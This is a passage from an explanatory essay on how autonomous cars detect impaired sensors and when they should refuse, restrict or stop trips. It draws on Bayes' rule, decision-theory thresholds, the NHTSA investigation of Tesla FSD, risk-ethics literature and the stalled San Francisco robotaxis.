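Here **1** is a column of ones, and multiplying by it adds up the rows. The right-hand side takes far less work than the full multiplication, so it makes a quick check. If the two sides differ by more than rounding would explain, the system repeats the suspect calculation when the chip is idle and compares the results bit by bit. With this and related checks, monitoring reduced ByteDance's training performance by 0.86%. A carmaker could in principle do the same with a driving network. No single method is enough, though. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that error correction protects memory well and that running a calculation twice makes processors more reliable, but silent errors still get through.

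### Why an impaired sensor can look healthy

A thin film on a lens softens the picture and lowers its contrast, and so does mist. Software that has only the picture may be unable to tell which is the cause. If the film builds up over months, software that adjusts itself to recent pictures may come to treat the haze as normal. Where dirt completely blocks part of the view, the camera can't show whether a cyclist is there.

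The same impairment can therefore degrade both the driving and the diagnosis. Fleck and colleagues identified the combined effect of sensor wear and AI processing as a gap in how manufacturers validate their cars. A carmaker may know how much salt a camera housing can withstand but not how images from a salt-scratched camera affect the software that processes them. A fault in a computer can also corrupt its self-test, so a separate, simpler processor should supervise the computer.

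Comparing sensors with each other helps only if they don't fail for the same reason. Road salt can cover the camera and the laser scanner at the same time. One knock to a shared bracket can turn two cameras by the same angle, so that they still agree but are both wrong. Low sun can dazzle every forward-facing camera. A weak power supply can disturb all the sensors and the computer that compares them.

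Neglect is a shared cause of failure, since an owner who skips one task has often skipped others. Checks that are close to independent on a well-kept test car may fail together on that owner's car. Engineers easily overlook this dependence. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* cites evidence that analysts tend to believe events are independent once they have drawn them as separate boxes in a diagram. A reasonable defence is to ask, for each pair of checks, what single event or omission could disable both.

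### How many alarms are real

Suppose that 1% of trips start with a blocked camera, and that a test catches 95% of the blocked cameras but raises a false alarm on 2% of the trips with a clear camera. Most people would call this a good test.

In 10,000 trips, 100 start with a blocked camera, and the test catches 95 of them. The other 9,900 trips start with a clear camera, and the test raises a false alarm on 198. That makes 293 alarms, of which 95 are real, or about 32%. If the car refused to drive on every alarm, two refusals out of three would be mistakes. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

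P(blocked, given an alarm) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of trips with a blocked camera, *s* is the share of blocked cameras that the test catches, and *f* is the false alarm rate. The problem is that clear cameras are so much more common that even 2% of them outnumber all the blocked ones.

For an owner who makes two trips a day, this comes to about 14 false alarms and 7 real ones a year. After a few months, he may well stop reading the alarms. Drivers of diesel lorries with faulty fluid sensors have had a similar experience.

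A second test that is just as accurate and makes its errors independently would reduce false alarms if the car treated the camera as blocked only when both tests detected a blockage. About 90 of the 95 real alarms would remain, along with about four (2%) of the 198 false ones. About 96% of the alarms would then be real, but the car would miss about ten blocked cameras in every 100, up from five.

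Much of that gain disappears if the tests tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose both look at the same picture, and both take a shadow across the lens for dirt. The table shows what happens as the second test becomes more likely to repeat a false alarm from the first, if it still confirms 95% of the real ones:

| Chance that the second test repeats a false alarm | False double alarms in 10,000 trips | Share of double alarms that are real |
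|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 4 | 96% |
| 10% | 20 | 82% |
| 50% | 99 | 48% |
| 100% | 198 | 31% |

If the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the car's refusal is still more likely to be wrong than right, and the owner is barely better off than with one test.

A designer who worries more about missed faults could have the car act when either test raises an alarm. If the tests are independent, the car misses one blocked camera in 400. If the second test misses half of the blocked cameras that the first misses, the car misses ten times as many. Independent tests also nearly double the false alarms, so only about 20% of alarms are real.

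A good second test should therefore work differently from the first. The car can wash the lens and test the camera again, though a scratch or a film of oil may remain. It can check whether the camera detects a street sign that the laser scanner has found. It can also ask the person in the driveway to look at the lens. His answer is fairly independent of the car's own tests, as long as he has no strong reason to say that everything is fine.

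A car is justified in taking an alarm more seriously when cleaning is overdue, because the alarm is more likely to be true. Suppose the owner has ignored several cleaning notices, and past data show that 20% of trips in such cars start with a blocked camera. With the same test, about 92% of the alarms would then be real.

A test that finds nothing is also weaker evidence that the camera is clear when the car has been neglected. If the camera is blocked on 1% of trips, it is blocked on about one in 1,900 of the trips where the test finds nothing. If it is blocked on 20% of trips, the figure is about one in 79. An owner who has ignored the notices therefore has a weaker case when he says the car found nothing wrong.

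It can be hard to tell which warnings were correct. One of the methods that Lei and colleagues used gave 21 warnings of unusual results. They traced 11 to GPUs with reproducible faults. Another six came from a single GPU that looked highly suspicious but passed the existing offline tests. Between 52% and 81% of the warnings were correct, depending on whether those six are counted as correct. A carmaker will face the same ambiguity whenever a car gives a warning but the workshop finds nothing wrong.

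### The US investigation of Tesla's degradation warnings

The largest public test of these questions concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. It observes the road with cameras alone. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

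In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into whether that software works. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's summary of the first stage, lists nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes investigators had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

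This is what one would expect when driving and diagnosis depend on the same camera images. The glare or dust that hid the other vehicle may also have hidden the evidence that the cameras were working poorly.

Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla also told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

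On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to a second stage, an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency is concerned about the updated software as well as the original, and it planned to analyse six more recent incidents. An engineering analysis is the last step before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall (快科技, 2026, *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件*).

In its letter to Tesla of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked how many true and false positives and negatives both versions of the software had produced, and where Tesla had set the threshold. Those counts matter because crashes alone can't show how good the software is. Investigators looked for crashes, so their list omits any trip on which the software gave a timely warning and nothing happened. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla's efforts since April 2023 to reduce false alarms had led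 to more missed detections.

NHTSA also asked Tesla why it changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and requested any studies of the effect on drivers. A driver who believes that the car has everything under control can easily miss a silent yellow message, and the agency suspects that some drivers in the nine crashes didn't realise they had to step in. Making an alert less prominent can be justified if it is usually false, because people learn to ignore false alerts, but it doesn't improve the detection behind the alert.

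Tesla's case rests partly on its choice of sensors. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that the ambiguity created when sensors disagree is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor (试驾备忘录, 2026, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*). Tesla said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting", a way of using the raw camera signal to eliminate the loss of performance in glare. When the second stage of NHTSA's investigation opened, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had installed its updated detection software or in which cars. Tesla's website states that drivers must actively supervise FSD, which doesn't make the car autonomous, but Musk has written that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

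Disagreement between radar and cameras is useful for self-diagnosis because it can prompt the car to slow down or run another test, though Musk has a point that a car that brakes hard whenever they differ would be dangerous. Several cameras can check each other for a dirty lens, but much less well for fog, which affects all of them. Tesla may have had its own doubts. One document it gave investigators is titled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency has asked for everything connected with it.

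Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, with fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond. The investigation appears to have had no outcome so far. On 5 December, 试驾备忘录 described it without mentioning a recall or a closure, but this is weak evidence because the article is labelled as AI-generated from public information.

The investigation concerns glare, fog and airborne dust, and it does not allege that any owner neglected maintenance. The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle can't clear by itself, which excludes ordinary rain that the wipers can handle. The investigation is still relevant to neglect, because a car with a dirty lens must also detect from its own images that its view is impaired. Dirt can also make glare worse, because a film on the lens scatters sunlight. A camera that works well enough on a dull morning may therefore be useless at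 sunset.

The dirty lens is easier to deal with than fog in one respect, because last week's dirt is already there in the driveway, where the car has time to wash the lens and repeat the test. Fog can appear in the middle of a trip, when the car has seconds to react. But Tesla's software only has to alert a driver who can take over. The car in the running example has no steering wheel, so if it misses the fault, its passenger can't steer around the cyclist.

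## Setting the threshold for refusal

In the blocked-camera example, 32% of the car's camera alarms are real. Whether the car should refuse to drive after an alarm depends on how much harm a trip with a blocked camera would do and how much harm refusing would do. In decision theory, these two harms determine a threshold, the probability of impairment above which refusing is expected to do less harm than driving.

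### Deriving the rule

Let *p* now be the probability that the system is impaired, given everything it has measured. Let *h*₁ be the expected harm of continuing if it is impaired, *h*₀ the expected harm of continuing if it is not, and *r* the expected harm of refusing. Expected harm is an average over many identical situations, so *h*₁ already includes the many trips with a blocked camera that end without a crash.

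The expected harm of continuing is *ph*₁ + (1 − *p*)*h*₀. The system should refuse when this is more than *r*. If an impaired system does more harm than a healthy one, that happens when:

*p* > (*r* − *h*₀) / (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic medical form as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and *H* the net harm of treating someone who isn't. For the car, the treatment is refusal, so *B* = *h*₁ − *r* and *H* = *r* − *h*₀, which gives the formula above. Engineers similarly decide whether to repair a structure after an imperfect inspection by comparing the expected costs of repairing it and leaving it alone (*A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support*, 2021).

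The table applies the rule to the car with the dirty camera. All the harms are illustrative and use a scale where *h*₀ = 0 and *h*₁ = 100.

| Trip | Harm of refusing (*r*) | Threshold | Response to a 32% alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commute | 5 | 5% | Refuse, because continuing has an expected harm of 32 |
| Fleeing a wildfire some way off | 80 | 80% | Drive |
| Fleeing a fire at the end of the street | 120 | None | Drive |

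In the last row, the formula gives a threshold of 120%, which no probability can reach. If staying put is worse than attempting the trip with a camera that is certainly blocked, no alarm justifies a refusal, and the same can be true of a defibrillator.

Neglect affects the formula's result only through *p*. The 92% alarm from the car with several ignored cleaning notices is above the 80% threshold, so that car would refuse to drive its owner away from the more distant wildfire. Most people would find this refusal hard to accept, and it results partly from giving the car only two options.

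### Restricting the trip or repeating the test

A restricted trip has its own expected harms, and the designer should choose whichever response has the lowest total. If the car drives slowly and keeps to quiet roads, a commute takes a little longer. In a wildfire, driving slowly is itself dangerous, so restriction has a harm of 30 in the table even if the camera is clear.

| Trip and response | Harm if the camera is clear | Harm if it is blocked | Expected harm at 32% | Expected harm at 92% |
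|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute: continue | 0 | 100 | 32 | 92 |
| Commute: restrict | 1 | 21 | 7.4 | 19.4 |
| Commute: refuse | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wildfire: continue | 0 | 100 | 32 | 92 |
| Wildfire: restrict | 30 | 60 | 39.6 | 57.6 |
| Wildfire: refuse | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

On the commute, the car should drive normally if *p* is below about 1%, restrict itself from there to 20%, and refuse above 20%. In the wildfire, it should drive normally up to 43% and restrict itself above that. It should never refuse in the wildfire, because escaping slowly is less harmful than staying, even with a blocked camera. The neglected car with the 92% alarm should therefore drive its owner out slowly.

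The car can also gather more evidence before it decides. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added testing to a doctor's options and derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above the upper one, and tests first if it is in between.

In the driveway, the car could wash the lens and run a second, independent test that is equally accurate. If that test finds nothing, the probability of a blocked camera falls from 32% to about 2.4%, and the commute can go ahead. Averaged over both possible results, the second test lowers the expected harm of the commute from 5 to about 3.2, before counting any harm from the delay. If the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the expected harm falls only to about 4.9, and even a short delay could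 cancel the benefit.

### Accepting risk and imposing it

The calculation so far adds up everybody's harm, but the owner may be willing to accept a risk to himself, and many people think that is his right. John Stuart Mill gave the standard argument in *On Liberty* (1859), using the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is certain to collapse and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is only a danger, Mill thought people should warn him and let him go, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. Mill made exceptions for children and people unable to think clearly.

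A 32% alarm indicates a danger but not certain harm. Under Mill's argument, a car on an empty private track should warn its owner of the danger and then drive. The argument doesn't extend to a public street, where a cyclist could be hurt, because Mill held people accountable for acts that damage the interests of others.

Suppose that 60 of the 100 units of harm would fall on the owner and 40 on people outside the car. If the owner accepts his share and the designer leaves it out, the threshold for the commute rises from 5% to 5/40, or 12.5%. A 32% alarm still justifies refusing. In the wildfire, refusing does 80 units of harm, twice the 40 that would fall on outsiders, so the car should always drive. With these numbers, the owner's consent changes the decision only for commutes with an alarm between 5% and 12.5%, and for the wildfire when the alarm is above 80%.

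If the owner's daughter borrows the car, she can accept the risk only if she knows about the camera, and a child in the back seat can't accept it at all.

Critics of machines that overrule their users often call them paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* suggests reserving the word for interfering with someone without their consent and *only* because it is supposed to do them good. A refusal that a designer would justify by the danger to cyclists alone is not paternalistic under this definition, even if it also protects the owner.

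When the owner is the only person at risk, soft paternalists would stop him just long enough to establish that he is acting voluntarily and knows the danger. The car could show him the smeared picture, ask him to confirm and then drive. Hard paternalists would sometimes stop him even if he knows the danger and chooses to go. One argument for hard paternalism is that people might agree to such limits in advance, as they might agree to compulsory seat belts, because they know they undervalue future safety when they are in a hurry. This argument is persuasive if the buyer had a real choice of settings, but much less so if he ticked a box to get the car started.

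*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) describes how residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars being tested there and slashed their tyres. One resident, whose son had nearly been hit, objected that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of a "beta test". The paper argues that a company can wrong people outside the car without injuring them, by holding unchecked power over their safety. If that is right, it matters who sets the threshold as well as where it is set, and a public regulator whose decision residents can contest would be a better choice than the owner or the manufacturer.

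Taken too far, this argument would rule out driving altogether. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines the problem that an absolute right against having risk imposed on us would rule out ordinary activities, and finds no easy way to say how much risk would violate a weaker right. The philosopher Rahul Kumar, whose work Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss, offers the more workable standard that people are entitled to expect drivers to keep the risk within acceptable limits. A well-maintained car can meet that expectation, but one whose owner has neglected its camera for weeks may not.

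The choice of perspective also affects whether minimising expected harm is the right aim. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines a rescue service that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Someone who faces this choice once may reasonably prefer the certain rescue. But for a designer who decides a hundred such cases in advance, gambling every time saves 150 people on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than the safe option would.

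A carmaker is in the designer's position, which supports the expected-harm rule. An owner might reasonably want more caution on his own trips, and the carmaker could let him lower the threshold. Letting him raise it is riskier for everyone else. Thoma cites the concern that owners of adjustable cars would each pick a selfish setting, even though they would all prefer that everyone pick a considerate one.

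Thoma's result assumes the cases are independent. A wildfire affects every car in a town at once, so a wrong threshold could strand many households.

### Fixed limits on risk

The expected-harm rule permits any level of danger to a stranger if the trip matters enough to the owner. Many regulators therefore add a limit on that danger that benefits can't normally outweigh.

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) makes decisions, combines the two approaches. HSE treats risks above an upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. Below that limit, it weighs costs against benefits. The limit is an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society.

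Those limits would do little to restrain a private car. Suppose a neglected car has a 1 in 100 chance of killing a pedestrian within a year, a very high risk for one vehicle. If 10,000 pedestrians share that risk equally, each faces a one in a million chance of being killed, a hundredth of HSE's limit. A limit on each person's risk suits a factory, which has the same neighbours every day, but for cars a regulator would need to limit the danger each vehicle creates, for example by setting a maximum risk to others per mile. It could also forbid a car to drive too fast to stop within the distance its sensors reliably cover.

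One advantage of a fixed limit is that neither an owner nor a company can shift it by insisting that a trip is important. However, HSE acknowledges that such limits often lead to decisions based on highly unrealistic worst cases, which overstate the risk.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) that a facility should not operate at an unacceptable level of risk unless there is no alternative. ONR recognises that at some sites, such as stores of hazardous material, shutting down doesn't remove the danger. The site's owner must then show that no reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk further in the short term, and must have a plan for reducing it later. A poorly maintained autonomous car could follow the same pattern when people need to escape a wildfire. It would accept more risk than usual because staying is no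 safer, drive as cautiously as the fire allows, and refuse further trips once everyone is out.

British safety law also weights the calculation in favour of the people at risk. Whoever creates a risk must reduce it unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate, and for high risks ONR starts from a factor of ten. Multiplying the 40 units of harm to outsiders by ten raises *h*₁ from 100 to 460, which lowers the threshold for the commute from 5% to about 1%. It would also lower the wildfire threshold to 17%, so the 32% alarm would keep the family at home. But the law's test compares risk with a sacrifice of "money, time or trouble". The factor of ten is therefore reasonable for the commute, where the owner would lose only time, but not for the wildfire, where he might die.

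### Estimating the harms and the reason for the trip

The numbers so far are invented, and real ones will be rough. The earlier example assumed one incident per million miles for a healthy car and one per 10,000 for an impaired car. At those rates, if an incident does $200,000 of harm on average, a ten-mile trip has an *h*₀ of $2 and an *h*₁ of $200. A 32% alarm then justifies refusing only if missing the trip would cost less than about $65. If an incident does $50,000 of harm, that threshold falls to about $16. Missing a commute can cost less than $16, or far more than $65 if it loses somebody a job.

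The value of *h*₁ should be the harm of a trip with a blocked camera, $200. It is easy to enter the harm of a crash, $200,000, by mistake, which would make the threshold about a thousand times too low. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a related mistake in medicine, in which doctors define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent and so count that outcome twice.

When the costs are hard to measure, *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) recommends varying their ratio and reporting the point at which the decision changes. The $65 above is such a point. It is more useful to a regulator than a single threshold because people can argue about whether a missed trip is worth more or less than $65 without agreeing on its exact value.

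Data on other vehicles may not apply to a particular vehicle. Burri (2022) argues that the risk estimates available to someone making a decision will probably not match that person's particular situation. A carmaker may know the crash rate for all its cars with blocked cameras, but not the rate for one car with a blocked camera on a particular road at sunset.

The harm of refusing includes any harm from what the owner does instead. If he drives to work in a 20-year-old car after a bad night's sleep, the refusal may have made the road more dangerous. Once a trip has begun, *r* also includes the danger and obstruction that a stopped car causes. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists incidents of this kind. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026 a driverless car in Austin reportedly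 stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle.

The car usually has no information about why its owner wants to travel. It may have a destination and a time, but someone going to the hospital could be visiting a patient, starting a shift or having a heart attack. Averaging *r* across trips doesn't solve this. If one trip in 1,000 is an emergency with an *r* of 80 and the rest have an *r* of 5, the average is just under 5.1, and the car would treat the emergency like a commute.

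The car could ask whether the trip is an emergency, but some owners would lie. If 1% of owners on ordinary trips claimed an emergency, only about one claim in 11 would be true. The average *r* among people making the claim would be about 12, still too low to justify driving on a 32% alarm. The claim would justify driving only if fewer than about two in 1,000 owners on ordinary trips lied. Better evidence, such as an official evacuation order covering the owner's address, would help. Deciding who may overrule the car without such evidence is part of designing overrides.

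### When the manufacturer chooses the numbers

A carmaker that fears being sued has a reason to set *r* too low, because a court may make it pay for a crash but will seldom make it pay for a missed appointment. If it sets *r* to 0.5 for the commute when the true harm is 5, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.5%. In the earlier example, a neglected car whose test found nothing still had a 1 in 79 chance, or about 1.3%, of a blocked camera. That car would drive at the correct threshold but refuse at the carmaker's.

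Fear of rare but enormous losses could push the threshold in the same direction. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) compares a decision-maker who minimises average loss with one who minimises the average of only the worst losses. They choose the same threshold only if the ratio between the costs of the two kinds of error is the same in the worst cases as on average. A refused commute costs about the same every time, while a crash can occasionally lead to a ruinous verdict, so a company focused on the worst cases would refuse more often.

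This is an argument about incentives, and there is no direct evidence that carmakers set *r* too low. Some incentives work the other way. A robotaxi company loses a fare whenever a car refuses a trip, but a car that stops on the road can now cost it more. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the fines will apply to blockages of more than 30 minutes. A company that sells cars to private owners has already been paid, though a stranded customer may not buy from it again.

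A regulator could check a company's numbers by having workshops inspect cars that only just crossed the refusal threshold. If the company states a threshold of 5%, about one in 20 of those cars should be impaired. If inspectors who can reliably detect the fault find it in only one in 200, the company's real threshold is closer to 0.5%, or its software is overestimating *p*.

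## Choosing between refusing to start, restricting and stopping

Designers need different rules for starting, continuing and stopping because a car in the driveway can stay parked, while one on a motorway first has to reach a place where it can stop.

### Checks before the start

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself at up to 130 km/h while a driver stays ready to take over. It applies on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing directions. The regulation came into force in January 2021.

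The system is off after every engine start. When the driver switches it on, it may become active only if the driver is belted in and available, the weather and road are suitable, no failure affects safe operation, the data recorder works and the system passes its self-check. The recorder doesn't affect how the car drives, but without it investigators might not be able to tell after a crash whether the driver or the system was in control.

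The self-check runs continuously and covers the sensors' range as well as failures. After a start, for example, the system should have detected at least one object at least as far away as the range the manufacturer declared. The manufacturer has to allow for sensors deteriorating over the life of the car when it declares that range. The conditions for activation don't include a service date, so a car overdue for calibration can still activate the system if its self-check passes.

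The example car would probably fail this check because dirt shortens its camera's range and its computer is producing errors. But even a car with no faults would have difficulty passing it in a driveway, because seeing a garage door five metres away doesn't show that a camera can see clearly at 100 metres. If a car has a steering wheel, a person can drive it until the check is complete. A car without one has to start moving before it has confirmed its camera's range, so it should start slowly.

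Drone autopilots make a similar decision before take-off. ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source autopilots, run checks before enabling a drone's motors, a step called arming. A missing compass calibration or too large a difference between two motion sensors' readings can prevent arming, though a pilot can sometimes override the checks. These checks apply only on the ground. Cutting the motors in the air would make the drone fall, so if a problem develops in flight, the autopilot follows separate rules that typically make the drone fly home or land.

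### When a person can drive instead

A car with a steering wheel can disable self-driving and still let its owner drive. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, part of the Model S manual, tells owners to make sure all cameras are clean before each drive. If something blocks or blinds a camera, the car displays a message and its self-driving features may be unavailable. The driver can clean the lens or drive without those features.

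Disabling automated driving while still allowing manual driving is a much milder refusal than a lockout. The owner loses some convenience but can still make the trip, so the manufacturer can set a low threshold for this restriction. It still carries risk because a tired driver may be more dangerous than a slightly impaired system, and someone who rarely drives manually may be out of practice.

If a car has no steering wheel or pedals, nobody can drive it when its automated system refuses to. The missing controls also make repairs harder. After some service visits, Tesla owners have to drive a short distance so that the car can calibrate its cameras. The example car would have to make that drive itself, using the uncalibrated camera. A manufacturer could have workshops calibrate the camera against fixed targets while the car stands still, or let the car calibrate itself at walking pace in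 a closed yard.

### Shrinking the operational design domain

Ian Colwell and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a car should change its operational design domain while running to match what it can still do. Kröger and Brettin cite this idea of a restricted domain and a related proposal for small domains that cover unusual conditions, such as one for driving more slowly when it is freezing.

To build such a restriction, a designer has to turn the impairment into limits. UN Regulation 157 does this for speed, because the system's top speed at any moment depends on the weather and the current ability of its sensors. Suppose the example car can reliably detect obstacles up to a distance *d*. It takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at a rate *a*. It can stop in time for a stationary obstacle if its speed *v* satisfies:

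*vt* + *v*² / (2*a*) ≤ *d*

The table uses a reaction time of half a second and gentle braking at 4 metres per second squared. The last column shows the error in locating an object at that distance when the camera points one degree off.

| Reliable range | Highest speed | Sideways error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 95 km/h | 1.75 m |
| 40 m | 58 km/h | 0.70 m |
| 20 m | 39 km/h | 0.35 m |
| 10 m | 26 km/h | 0.17 m |

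Slowing down therefore helps with both dirt and misalignment, because the car needs to judge only nearer objects. It also lets the car leave the driveway. If the camera has just detected a parked van 20 metres away, the car can drive at up to 39 km/h and speed up as it detects things further off.

These limits don't cover every hazard. An oncoming car also closes the gap, and a child can run out from behind the van. If an opaque patch of mud hides part of the view, the reliable range in that direction is zero, and no speed limit makes up for it unless another sensor covers the same area. Slowing down also does little about the computer errors, although the car travels a shorter distance during each one.

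The owner's whole route has to fall within the restricted domain. If he can only get to work by motorway, a limit of 39 km/h is effectively a refusal, and the car should tell him before he leaves that it can't make the trip. If the restriction allows only daylight driving, the car should check that it will arrive before dark. A fault that appears on the motorway is harder to handle, because the car is already outside its new domain and needs a safe way back into it.

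Regulators can impose restrictions too. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that a regulator ordered Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, off the state's freeways in November. The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The case shows that a regulator can bar a fleet from one type of road instead of shutting it down, though the order had nothing to do with maintenance.

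### Which faults permit degraded driving

A manufacturer can decide in advance which faults allow a car to keep driving and which require it to stop. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, do this for a hypothetical driverless car with 18 main components, including eight sensors and two computers. They start with this table:

| Response | Faults |
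|---|---|
| Degraded driving | Failure of cameras, laser scanners or radars; misaligned or dirty sensors; failure of one computer, network path or power supply |
| Controlled stop | Excessive network delay; failure of a steering or braking actuator |

It makes sense to respond differently to a computer failure than to the failure of an actuator, a part that turns a command into movement, such as a steering motor. A car with two computers can use the second one if the first fails, but a car that can't steer properly may not be able to follow any route.

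Each response requires the car to keep a minimum share of the abilities it has when in good order. For degraded driving, it must keep at least 70% of its ability to perceive its surroundings and 90% of its ability to control its movement. A controlled stop requires only 50% and 80%, so a car may be too impaired to continue its trip but still able to stop properly.

When Ferreira and Fallahi tested the car, it met every requirement when they averaged its abilities over all directions, but it failed in six cases when they checked each direction separately. The worst case was in fog after the radars had failed, when the car could no longer judge well enough how fast things ahead were moving.

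They then tried all 32 ways of assigning the five sensor faults to either degraded driving or a controlled stop. The car passed under only four, all of which made it stop after losing its cameras, laser scanners or radars. Dirty and misaligned sensors could be assigned to either response. On this model, the example car could drive slowly with a dirty camera but would have to stop if its cameras failed altogether.

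That result is weak evidence about real cars, because the researchers chose the inputs to demonstrate their method. For example, they assumed that a dirty sensor keeps 60% of its usefulness and a misaligned one keeps 70%. The model also covers only one kind of fault at a time. If those two percentages multiplied, a camera that was both dirty and misaligned would keep 42% of its usefulness, and that figure leaves out the example car's computer errors.

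The choice of row also affects what the car costs to build. A car that only has to stop after a fault needs less backup equipment than one that has to keep driving. When Ferreira and Fallahi removed sensors one at a time, the car failed its directional checks in 292 additional cases under the original table. When it had to stop for all five sensor faults, the number fell to 73. So a manufacturer can save money by making its cars stop more readily. The model leaves out the cost of towing and interrupted trips, much of which would fall on the owner or other road users.

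### Predicting whether a damaged car can hold its path

A fixed table can't distinguish a steering motor that has lost a tenth of its movement from one that has lost nine tenths. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (Reuter, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how far a damaged car would stray from its planned path, so that the car can rule out manoeuvres it would perform too badly.

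They simulated a research vehicle whose four wheels can each steer, drive and brake independently. They combined each of 222 stretches of the ring road in Braunschweig, Germany, with 15 manoeuvres and ten states of damage, including no damage. In each of the 33,300 runs, they recorded how far the car strayed sideways.

They trained a neural network on most of the runs to predict a range for that distance, from a low estimate *L* to a high one *H*. A network's own range can be too narrow, so they corrected it with a technique called conformal prediction. It uses 4,000 runs that the network hasn't seen. For each, it calculates how far the true distance *y* fell outside the range:

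*E* = max(*L* − *y*, *y* − *H*)

*E* is negative if *y* was inside the range. The technique then finds a value *Q* that is at least as large as about 90% of the *E* values, and uses *L* − *Q* to *H* + *Q* as the new range. If future cases resemble those 4,000, the new range will contain the true distance at least 90% of the time, even if the network is poor, though the ranges will then be wider.

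On another 4,000 runs, a single correction for all roads gave ranges that were right 90.8% of the time overall, but 94.3% on straighter roads and only 84.8% on more curved ones. Reuter and colleagues therefore corrected the two groups separately, which brought both to just over 90%. A regulator should ask for this kind of breakdown, because a guarantee that holds on average may fail in the conditions where it matters most for a damaged car.

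In one example, the car approaches an obstacle at 50 km/h and can either change lanes or stop. It has severe steering damage, and its right rear wheel can turn through only 8% of its normal angle. For the gentlest lane change, the method predicts that the car will stray by up to 45 cm, and in the simulation it strayed by 26 cm. For the sharpest, the method predicts 87 cm. The limit is 67.5 cm, so the car may make the gentlest lane change but not the sharpest. If it has to reject every manoeuvre, it stops in its lane.

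The 90% guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a car that makes 20 manoeuvres on a trip could expect about two to fall outside the predicted range. Some of those would go better than predicted, and others would still stay in the lane. A manufacturer could require 99.9%, but the ranges would be wider and the car would reject more manoeuvres that it could have performed safely. The results come entirely from simulation, and the guarantee doesn't cover kinds of damage or roads that the simulations didn't include. The method also relies on the car's self-diagnosis to determine how much movement each actuator has left.

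Reuter and colleagues' method would be of little use for the example car, whose steering works but whose camera is misaligned. If the camera shows a cyclist 70 cm from where she is, the car may plan a path too close to her and then follow it accurately. Reuter and colleagues say their method doesn't assess how well a car perceives moving objects. A manufacturer could try something similar for cameras, using recordings made through dirty and misaligned lenses, but would first have to collect enough recordings.

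### The robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the power cut caused a surge of these requests. Replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

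Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* describes Waymo's data as showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some cars may have stopped more than once, so the number of cars could be lower.

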